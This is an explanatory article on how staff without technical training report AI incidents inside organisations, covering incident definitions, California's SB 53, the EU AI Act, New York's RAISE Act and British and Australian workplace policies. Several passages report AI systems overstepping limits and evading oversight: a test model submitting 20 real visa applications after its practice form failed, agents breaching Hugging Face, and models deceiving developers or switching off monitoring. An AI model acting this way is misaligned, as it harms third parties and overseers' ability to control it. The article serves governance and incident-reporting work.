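# How staff without technical training report AI safety incidents inside organisations

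## What is internal AI incident reporting, and who is expected to do it?

Internal AI incident reporting is the practice of staff telling their own organisation that an AI system has caused harm, or could have. The organisation may be a deployer, such as a hospital that uses AI, or a developer that builds the systems. Staff may report to a manager or through a form, an email address or an anonymous hotline. Any such route is called a reporting channel. Someone then triages the reports, which means doing an initial sort by how serious they are and who should deal with them.

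Much of the writing on "incident reporting" in AI concerns the reports that companies send to governments. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term to mean a formal notification to a public authority. External reporting depends on internal reporting, since a company can notify a regulator only of what it has found out. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its test environment.

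### Incident, hazard and near miss

The usual starting point for definitions is the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. They list four kinds:

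- harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

In this list, harm to health includes psychological harm, harm to property includes a firm's financial loss, and "use" includes misuse.

In the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because someone caught it.

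Suppose an AI tool that writes up medical consultations records "no known allergies" for a patient who has just mentioned a penicillin allergy. If the patient then receives penicillin and reacts to it, that is an AI incident. If a pharmacist questions the prescription in time, it is a near miss, which counts as a hazard. If nobody has prescribed anything yet, the false note is still a hazard.

Governments and researchers have not settled on these terms. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own working definition counts near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm" in its definition, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The OECD asked the international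 standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn its reporting framework into a standard, as Garris recounts in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, but the resulting working draft contains a rival to the OECD's definition. The draft defines an AI incident as an event that results or can result in harm, including near misses.

The same event can be classified differently depending on the definition used. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that the developer Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Over two separate months it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. This episode is probably a hazard under the OECD's definitions and an incident under Wei and Heim's.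 Laws set their own thresholds. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, a breach of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

For an employee, the category that matters is the reportable incident, meaning whatever the organisation's rules tell staff to report. There is good reason to make it wider than "AI incident", because whether an event counts as an incident or a hazard often depends on what happened afterwards. The person who spots the false allergy note may not know whether other patients' notes went wrong last week, but someone doing triage can find out. A wide rule makes more work for the people who read the reports, particularly where they must review each one by hand. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) raises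 this burden in discussing how much the law should require. Inside one organisation, the extra work seems acceptable, at least until the volume of reports becomes unmanageable.

### Incident reports, concerns and whistleblowing

An incident report describes what the system did, when it did it, and what happened next. A nurse who finds the false allergy note and fills in a form about it has made an incident report. The nurse doesn't have to know why the tool failed or accuse anybody.

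Staff can raise a concern about a decision even if no incident has occurred. The same nurse may think the hospital should never have let the tool write notes without a doctor checking them, and may tell the head of the department. Whoever made that decision can answer the concern, but a safety team sorting incident forms usually cannot.

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation, often with legal protection. The nurse would be whistleblowing, for example, if they told a regulator that managers had known about false allergy notes for months and had deleted the complaints.

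These categories overlap. One email can be an incident report, a concern and a disclosure at once, and a report that nobody answers may become a concern and eventually a disclosure. But confusing them does harm. A clerk who thinks that every report is a form of whistleblowing may wait for proof of wrongdoing before mentioning a wrong number on a screen. An allegation against a manager, if submitted on an ordinary incident form, may go to that same manager.

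Evidence from other industries supports keeping the channels separate. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and distinguished systems for learning from systems for holding someone to account. They set whistleblowing aside as a separate subject. They found that few systems try to do both, because the two aims call for opposite designs and people will not volunteer reports to a body that may fine them. Most of their cases are government-run schemes, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to a workplace where the person who reads an incident report also appraises the employee who filed it.

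### Who the non-specialist staff are

Non-specialist staff are people who use AI or work alongside it but have no technical training in it and no AI safety role. Many are experts in another field, which is often why they can see an AI's errors. The nurse is one example, and three more follow, all invented.

A caseworker in a benefits office uses a tool that scores claims for likely fraud. The caseworker notices that claimants with two surnames keep scoring high, apparently because the tool matches them to two different records. Some have already had their payments stopped.

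An accounts clerk might find that an AI assistant has changed a supplier's bank details because of an email, but be unable to tell whether the assistant made a mistake or a fraudster hid instructions in the message. That difference matters to specialists. In *AI Incident Management*, slides from the US standards agency NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose separate categories for attacks on AI systems and for harm from their misuse or malfunction, with a separate strand of work on each. A form that made the clerk choose between these categories would require the clerk to diagnose the cause.

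A recruiter works with software that ranks applicants. Each rejection looks ordinary, and the recruiter notices only after several months that hardly anyone returning from parental leave has reached an interview. This is the hardest of the cases to report because there was no single event to point to. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty at a much larger scale in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They tested a set of criteria for escalating incidents internationally on ten cases, and concluded that rules which assess incidents one at a time miss harms that build up from many small ones.

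Developers employ non-specialists too, such as office managers, recruiters, and contractors who rate a chatbot's answers. A contractor may also not know whether to use the developer's reporting channel or the staffing agency's.

It is not fully settled whether staff without technical training are expected to report AI incidents, though the OECD's later work leans towards yes. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a framework that lets anyone report, and the roles a reporter can choose from include a user of the system and a person it affected. Only seven of its 29 fields are compulsory, and the name and version of the AI system are not among them. A caseworker could fill in most of the seven, such as a title, a description and the type of harm. The harder one would be how the AI system relates to the incident, with options that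 include direct cause, contributing factor and overreliance.

However, that framework is for reports to governments and public monitors. The draft ISO/IEC standard built on it does not specify who is responsible for reporting an incident, to whom, or when, so each employer has to decide this in its own rules. Sidhu and colleagues found limited research on supporting voluntary reporters, for example on how people can report despite having little technical knowledge.

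### Why automatic monitoring does not replace them

Developers already use software to look for incidents. They run automatic filters over what goes into and comes out of their models, and they review logs afterwards for patterns the filters missed. These tools handle volumes that no human team could read, but Sidhu and colleagues call them necessary but insufficient.

Gomez and colleagues describe incidents in which the developer can observe the triggering event but not the harm, because the harm happens outside its systems. Staff at a deployer, by contrast, often see the harm but don't know what caused it. The false allergy note is fluent, polite and correctly formatted, and it breaks no content rule. The service is running and response times are normal. Only someone who heard the patient, or who knows the patient's history, can tell that the note is wrong.

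In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incident records from Microsoft's cloud business from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. Users often identified and reported cases where the model ran normally but produced bad output.

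This is weaker support than it first appears. The people who caught the incidents were engineers and customers, not clerical staff. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software, so the gap between monitors and people may well have narrowed since. The study shows that monitors missed a large share of what people caught, but it doesn't estimate how much non-specialist staff catch.

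Other industries offer a rough comparison. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which healthcare providers' reports most often revealed new incidents, while patients, families and the hospital's risk managers added others. In US aviation, air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in a federal database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and added information to another 7 per cent that also came from other sources. These secondary sources add a modest amount. My guess is that the share only staff can see might be larger for AI, because so many errors look like normal output.

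### The chain that a report depends on

A report is useful only if five things happen in order. Someone notices that something is wrong, judges it to be reportable, knows the channel for reporting it, and is willing to use that channel. Then whoever receives the report acts on it. A later step cannot make up for an earlier failure, so even an excellent hotline doesn't help with an error that nobody noticed.

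The losses compound quickly. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic, and each applies only to the incidents left after the previous step.

| Step | Success rate (invented) | Incidents left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the problem | 50% | 50 |
| They judge it reportable | 60% | 30 |
| They know the channel | 70% | 21 |
| They are willing to use it | 60% | about 13 |

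Multiplying the four proportions gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126, so staff report about 13 incidents in 100, even though at least half of the remaining incidents pass each step. Under-reporting is the other 87, which happen but which staff don't report. If recipients then act properly on 80 per cent of the reports, about ten of the 100 incidents get a proper response.

On these numbers, fixing one step completely helps less than one might hope. If an organisation taught every employee where to report, raising the third step from 70 to 100 per cent, it would hear about roughly 18 incidents instead of 13. Raising each of the four steps by ten percentage points would bring the total to about 24, nearly as many as the 25 it would hear about if staff noticed every incident and nothing else changed.

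The model is crude. Several people may see the same incident, and a second witness with the same odds, acting independently, would raise the chance of at least one report from 13 to about 24 per cent. But colleagues are seldom independent, because they tend to have the same training and the same manager. The steps also affect one another. An employee who reported something last year and heard nothing may well not report the next problem, so a failure at the fifth step can lower the rate at the fourth.

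That fifth step is easy to neglect. In the Microsoft records, Chen and colleagues found that many generative AI incidents had to move between teams before reaching the right one. They attributed this to the incidents having been reported by people rather than automated monitors. Those incidents also took longer to bring under control than incidents in other services, by a ratio of 1.12 to 0.65 (the company withheld the actual times). If reports from engineers and customers go to the wrong team first, a caseworker's description of "something odd with surnames" could easily be harder still to direct to the right one.

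The 13 reports also wouldn't be a fair sample of the 100 incidents, because sudden, visible failures get through the early steps more easily than slow ones like the recruiter's. The organisation sees only the reports, so it can't tell whether 13 incidents happened and staff reported them all, or 100 happened and most never led to a report. If a training course raised the number of reports to 24, a manager reading the monthly totals could think the AI had got worse.

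## What does the law require, and which staff does it cover?

The AI laws of California, New York and the EU require organisations to report AI incidents. They don't require a nurse, clerk or recruiter to report one personally, though a nurse may have separate professional duties to report danger to patients. But the deadline for reporting usually starts when the organisation learns of an incident, and it often learns from an employee. The laws differ a good deal in whether they give that employee a reporting channel, training or protection from retaliation.

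### California's duty to report

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its rules apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

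- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

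A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The event must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

The first three kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so only the deceptive model could count as a hazard. If a thief copies a model's weights but has not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

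A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The statute doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as discovery. Suppose a contractor who rates a chatbot's answers sees the model switch off a monitoring tool and mentions it to a supervisor, who dismisses it. The company could argue that it discovered the incident only weeks later, when an engineer read the logs. If that argument were accepted, a developer that made reporting difficult for its staff would discover fewer incidents and have to report fewer to the state.

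However, SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they identify critical safety incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to run a reporting channel for all staff, it would be legally bound to do so. SB 53 doesn't require developers to make that promise.

Staff can also report incidents directly to the state. The Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from members of the public, but it only has to review those from developers.

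### Who gets the anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal reporting channel for "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of a critical safety incident. These employees must be able to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the SB 53 transparency rules. Each month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but not with any officer or director accused in the report.

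This channel is for whistleblowing. It doesn't cover an employee who saw a model do something odd but has no view on whether it endangers the public. Companies' internal policies determine how that employee can report it.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also tell covered employees about their rights. Under Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, the developer can either display a notice permanently in the workplace and give equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and have them acknowledge it. The company doesn't have to notify anyone else, so an office manager may learn of these rights only from a notice on display.

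It isn't clear how many people are covered. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice, and the definition that decides who is covered is slightly wider because it includes unauthorised access to model weights that leads only to loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that, on a broad reading, anyone who works on information security could therefore be covered, while a narrow reading would cover only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are covered, and that a court may have to settle the question. On either reading, an office manager or a recruiter at a developer is almost certainly not covered.

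### What other employees can rely on

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblowing law, protects employees in every industry. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, quotes its terms. If an employee has reasonable cause to believe that something breaks a law or regulation, the employer may not retaliate against them for reporting it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. This applies whether or not such reporting is part of the employee's job. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees who are not "covered" to report violations of its rules in this way.

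In practice, protection for staff whom SB 53 does not cover depends on whether they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. Suppose an office manager at a large developer overhears engineers discussing a model that deceived its monitors three weeks ago, and learns that nobody has told the state. The 15-day reporting deadline has passed, so the office manager probably has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects a report to a manager or to the state. Now suppose the office manager overhears only that the next model looks dangerous. Building it breaks no law. A covered employee who reported that danger could have protection under SB 53, but the office manager would have none under either statute.

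Both statutes protect only employees, so a contractor who rates chatbot answers has less protection. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

SB 53 does not directly protect staff at deployers, but section 1102.5 still applies to them. A California recruiter who reports that ranking software seems to reject everyone returning from parental leave may well have reasonable cause to suspect unlawful discrimination. A clerk who reports that an AI assistant changed a supplier's bank details has seen a serious error, but one that may not have broken any law. Legal protection therefore depends on whether there is reasonable cause to suspect a breach of the law, which untrained staff are poorly placed to judge and which has little to do with how useful the report is.

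### The argument over the narrow scope

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that the definition of a covered employee excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and any employee whose work doesn't directly address the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin also considers the harm threshold far too high, and prefers a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025. That bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who act in good faith, with no minimum number of deaths. The Institute for Law & AI also criticises the California law's threshold, because a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify under its wording.

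The exclusions matter more because of how SB 53 is enforced. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state relies on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. This reliance on tips is a reason to protect a wide range of people who might supply them.

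In defence of the narrow scope, the institute observes that the people responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents are probably best placed to assess the risks, so their reports should be better informed. Section 1102.5 also gives more protection than Luskin acknowledges. The clause preserving other employees' rights, which Luskin finds unclear, expressly mentions employees who are not covered and their right to report violations of SB 53. "Reasonable cause to believe" is a fairly generous standard, since an employee can meet it and still be wrong.

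The point about expertise is a good reason to have experts judge the reports, but a weaker reason to restrict who may send them, because a company can triage a poorly informed report but can't act on one it never receives. Opening an anonymous channel to everyone would also make the covered employees who use it harder to identify, because a report could have come from more people. The institute notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to find out who wrote a report.

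Extending the legal protection might achieve less. An office manager would find it hard to show reasonable cause to believe that a model could kill more than 50 people, so the extension would help few untrained staff unless legislators also lowered that threshold.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's threshold is much lower. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

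- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One patient's severe reaction to penicillin could be enough to meet the definition. Near misses don't meet it, because it requires harm or a breach to have occurred.

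Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authorities. The deadline ranges from two to 15 days depending on the type and severity of the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. For a death, it is ten days. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that makes developers accountable and, "to a certain extent", users too.

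Article 26(5) sets out the duties of users, which the law calls deployers, and it matters most for their staff. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the developer, it takes over the reporting duty. The article also covers some hazards. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system. An employer can't do any of this unless its staff tell it what they see, but the article doesn't specify an internal channel for them to do so.

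Both articles cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs as an example, so the recruiter's ranking tool should qualify. The caseworker's fraud scores probably do too, since they affect access to public benefits. The nurse's note-writing tool might not, depending on whether it counts as a medical device, and the clerk's general assistant almost certainly doesn't. None of these four people can tell from using the software which category it is in.

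### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Articles 3(49), 26(5), 73 and 87.

| Article | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers and deployers support their staff's AI literacy | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
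| 26(5) | Deployers pass on serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents | Applies, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| 73 | Developers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | Applies on paper since August 2026 |
| 87 | EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act | Applies since August 2026 |

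Article 26(5) applies first to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and public services, and later to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

It is unclear whether the delay affects Article 73. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the delayed part. Under a transitional rule in the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already on the market when the delayed rules start will come under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Together these provisions suggest that Article 73 binds hardly any developers yet. This is an inference from the text, and a regulator could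 take a stricter view.

Under the transitional rule, if the recruiter's software stays much as it is, its developer and the recruiter's employer may never have to report incidents involving it. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the caseworker's employer could wait almost four more years before it has to pass on a serious incident.

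The guidance is unsettled too. The European Commission took comments on its draft until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. It isn't clear whether the Commission has issued one, so employers should check before relying on the draft's definitions and reporting template.

### Training and protection for staff in the EU

Article 4 covers all four of the invented employees because it applies to AI systems of every risk level. It also covers other people who operate or use AI on an organisation's behalf, which would include many contractors. Until July 2026, organisations had to ensure, as far as they could, that these people had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". These measures must take account of people's technical knowledge and the setting in which they use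 AI, but organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

According to the regulation's recitals, strict obligations didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies. Employers can still provide good training under the new wording, but a short course on writing prompts could plausibly be enough to comply. Article 4 doesn't mention incidents or reporting channels, and the law rests on few assumptions about whether training changes what staff report.

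Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, trainees and people who work for suppliers, as well as employees, so a contractor who rates chatbot answers has much better protection in the EU than in California. The directive also requires employers with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

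Article 87 protects reports of breaches of the AI Act, but most AI errors aren't breaches. A false allergy note, for example, doesn't show that anyone has broken the Act. While the high-risk rules are on hold, deployers also have fewer duties to breach, so their staff have less they can report under this article.

### The Code of Practice and New York's RAISE Act

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, already have separate duties. Many of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply. Kodama and Chen list the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the European AI Office: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property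 or the environment.

These duties have been used at least once, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 to the EU's AI Office. The breach fell below California's threshold, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable under EU law. Similar incidents in future may not be reportable.

The Code covers ordinary staff more broadly than SB 53 does. Signatories commit to telling their workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year, whatever their role. They also commit not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person obtained the information through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. That wording seems to include contractors. Signatories must also tell deployers and users which channels they can use to report incidents. This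 might help a nurse report an incident, if the hospital's IT department passes the information on.

A yearly notice about whistleblowing may not help someone who has only seen a strange output, and officials have focused on other issues. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the Code that includes these commitments. It provides a detailed checklist for dividing up responsibility for risk, but covers the measure on risk culture, which contains the commitments to workers, in less depth.

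New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as close to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. That leaves little time to redirect a report sent to the wrong team, which often happened to reports from people in Microsoft's incident records. According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's general whistleblowing law, unlike California's, covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

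### Australia's rule for government agencies

Australia's federal government comes closest to a duty designed for non-specialist staff. Version 2.0 of its policy on AI in government took effect in December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations*, the part of the policy that covers staff, requires agencies to set up "a pathway for staff to report AI safety concerns, including AI incidents" and introduce mandatory training on responsible AI use for all staff by December 2026.

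The policy doesn't limit the pathway to a job category, a level of risk or a suspected breach of law. A caseworker in an Australian federal agency should therefore be able to report the problem with two surnames this month. In an EU country, the law may not require a caseworker's employer to pass on the same problem until 2030. Australian agencies also need a clear process for AI incidents, in line with how they handle IT incidents, and a senior executive or governance body must oversee the remedy.

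The policy doesn't require the pathway to be anonymous or the agency to reply to the person who reported. It lists the pathway and the training as separate requirements, so an agency could meet both even if its course doesn't cover where to report. A small agency that uses little AI can amend an existing document or name someone to guide staff case by case. The policy binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't cover a nurse in a state hospital or a recruiter at a private firm.

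## How do organisations that use AI tell staff what to report?

Australia's policy requires federal agencies to give staff a way to report AI incidents, but each agency must decide what to tell them to report. Other employers must decide this too, with few examples to follow. Wei and Heim point to a shortage of guidance on the organisations, rules and norms that AI incident reporting needs. Several public bodies, most of them British, have published their instructions to staff. These differ on basic points, including whether staff should report a wrong answer from an AI tool.

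### Defra's instructions

The UK environment department, Defra, covers the subject on one web page. Defra's *Report an AI incident* is aimed at anyone who thinks the department's data may have gone into an AI tool inappropriately, and it carries a warning: "Report first, investigate after. Do not wait until you are sure." Staff should make a report if they, or someone on their team, may have:

- put OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material (a government marking for sensitive information) into a public AI tool
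- put any personal data into any AI tool
- used a tool with chat history or model training left on
- let a tool into Defra's files or systems without authorisation
- passed on AI output with sensitive or incorrect information about real people or systems

The employee must stop using the tool at once and leave everything as it is, so that investigators can see what happened. They then tell their line manager and the "information asset owner" (the person responsible for the data), and report the incident through the department's security process.

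This suits people without technical training because they can compare each event with what they remember doing, without knowing how the tool works. The words "may have" mean they don't need proof, and Defra tells anyone who is still unsure to report anyway.

The steps are less clear. Defra says staff must use the security process, but also that the manager and the asset owner will assess how serious the incident is and decide whether to escalate it to the information security team. An employee could reasonably conclude that telling the manager is enough. Staff also have to leave everything unchanged and, if the incident involved personal data, follow separate guidance on removing it. Someone who has pasted a list of farmers' addresses into a chatbot needs to know which to do first.

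All five events are things that an employee or a close colleague did, so employees will often be reporting themselves. Defra promises, "You will not be penalised for reporting in good faith." Read strictly, this protects the act of reporting but leaves open whether the employee could be disciplined for pasting in the addresses, which Defra could settle by adding a sentence.

The *School Online Safety Policy Template* (2025) from SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, requires staff to report AI incidents promptly. It also makes improper use of AI, including breaches of data protection standards, a disciplinary matter. A teacher who reports their own mistake therefore gives the school evidence that could be used to discipline them, although the template lets schools accept anonymous reports.

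### Leaked data and wrong answers

Defra's list is mostly about data going into AI tools. Only the last event concerns output, and it applies only once an employee has passed that output on. The nurse would have to report the false allergy note if it had gone into a record that other people use. The accounts clerk's assistant presumably had permission to open the supplier file, so its change to the bank details matches none of the five events. The recruiter's missing group of applicants doesn't match any of them either, and the caseworker's problem with two surnames probably doesn't.

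These employees could still report, since Defra encourages anyone in doubt to do so. But someone reading a list of data leaks may never wonder whether a biased ranking belongs on it, and an information security team may be unable to tell whether a ranking is biased.

Defra tells staff that most AI incidents come from a tool accessing data it should not. It gives no figures, and its own records might not show whether this is true, because an organisation that asks staff to report data leaks will mostly receive reports of that kind.

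Some councils' AI policies focus on data breaches and security incidents. Tunbridge Wells Borough Council's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* tells all staff to report data breaches and near misses immediately. Ceredigion County Council's *Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* requires staff to report any suspected or confirmed security incident to the data protection officer or the senior manager responsible for information risk.

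Part of the reason may be who writes the rules. Underwood and Beech (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, tell staff at Doncaster and Bassetlaw's hospitals to email any concern about an AI system to the information governance team, which handles data protection. Underwood heads that team, and Beech manages IT security. Data protection law also gives organisations 72 hours to report some personal data breaches to the regulator, and few wrong answers from AI systems trigger a similar deadline.

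Under the Doncaster policy, the clinical safety officer investigates incidents that affect clinical safety, and concerns about AI in research go to Datix, the incident-reporting software. A nurse who finds a false allergy note therefore has to write to a data protection mailbox and rely on someone there to forward the message to the clinical safety officer.

Other organisations do ask staff to report problems with AI output. The SWGfL template covers "inappropriate outputs" as well as misuse and data breaches. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* uses the same phrase for what staff can report, and adds that the department may pause a tool while it investigates. Most people would take "inappropriate" to mean offensive, so the word is a poor fit for errors such as a false allergy note. RDaSH, an NHS trust that runs mental health and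 community services, uses clearer wording and says staff should report incidents or concerns about an AI system's "performance or safety". However, it also directs concerns to its information governance team.

### The Reserve Bank of India's form

The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) gives more attention to AI that goes wrong while appearing to work. It describes models that keep running while their outputs become less and less accurate, with no warning. Its examples of incidents include biased lending decisions, chatbots that misunderstand customers, and AI agents that act beyond their intended scope.

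The committee attached a one-page sample, the Reserve Bank of India's *AI Incident Reporting Form*. Banks and other financial firms would use it to report to regulators, so the "submitting officer" who fills it in is probably not a cashier. It has tick-boxes for the type of use (credit decisions, fraud, customer support, marketing or other), whether an outside vendor was involved, and whether the impact was low, moderate or high. It also has spaces for the model's name, the suspected root cause and the immediate response.

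The most useful part of the form for ordinary staff is the description, which has prompts for what the model should have done, what it did instead, and how someone found out. The recruiter could answer all of them. The software should have ranked applicants on merit, but almost nobody returning from parental leave got an interview, and the recruiter noticed after several months. The recruiter would struggle with the rest of the form, even the date and time of the incident. They probably don't know which model the software runs on or why it behaves as it does, and the form doesn't define "moderate".

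The committee considers it enough for shared learning if firms report what they observed, where and how it went wrong, and what they did about it. An employer could likewise ask its staff only for this description and leave whoever does triage to fill in the rest.

Virginia's state government has a form that would be hard for a clerk to complete. Burroughs's *AI Incident Response Plan Form* has fields for the severity level, the primary cause, the reason existing controls failed, and any breach of the state's law on government data. It has separate spaces for the person who discovered the incident and the person who reported it, so a response team presumably completes it. It would be a mistake to give it to the employee who first noticed the problem.

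The Indian committee also wants regulators not to penalise a firm just for reporting an incident, provided the firm discloses it fully and corrects it in time. This would protect a bank from its regulator, but it would not help a cashier whose manager did not want to hear about the problem.

### Examples or a definition

Defra gives examples of what to report but no definition. Readers tend to treat a list as complete, so a recruiter whose problem isn't on it may not report it. RDaSH uses a general phrase, "performance or safety", without examples. The phrase covers everything, but a clerk who notices an odd bank detail has to decide whether it counts.

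Hospital incident reporting, which covers every kind of patient safety problem and not just AI, offers a way to combine a definition with examples. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* starts with a one-sentence definition: something unexpected or unintended happened, or failed to happen, and it harmed a patient or could have. It then restates the definition more plainly under the heading "What does this mean?" and gives examples. In one, a patient receives a drug they are known to be allergic to. In another, a patient invited for the wrong procedure queries it before attending.

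An AI version could do the same, using examples that broaden staff's idea of what to report. The allergy note, the changed bank details and the surnames would work better than five kinds of data leak, since staff are more likely to recognise a leak without help. At least one example should be a pattern that can't be tied to a single date.

### Actual harm or near misses too

All of these instructions let staff report events that have not caused harm. Defra's rule about personal data applies even if nobody misuses the data, so most of Defra's list consists of AI hazards. In the US, MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, which reproduces an activity description for a Medicare payment scheme, covers both actual harm and near misses. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, has also asked US clinicians to report AI errors, malfunctions and near misses to it.

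It is hard to say what counts as a near miss. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones, who works on incident reports from healthcare facilities, raises the case of a clinician who ignores an AI recommendation because it doesn't suit the patient. It isn't obvious that this is an event. Jones suggests that reports of such cases may be missing because many clinicians see bad recommendations as an expected part of working with AI.

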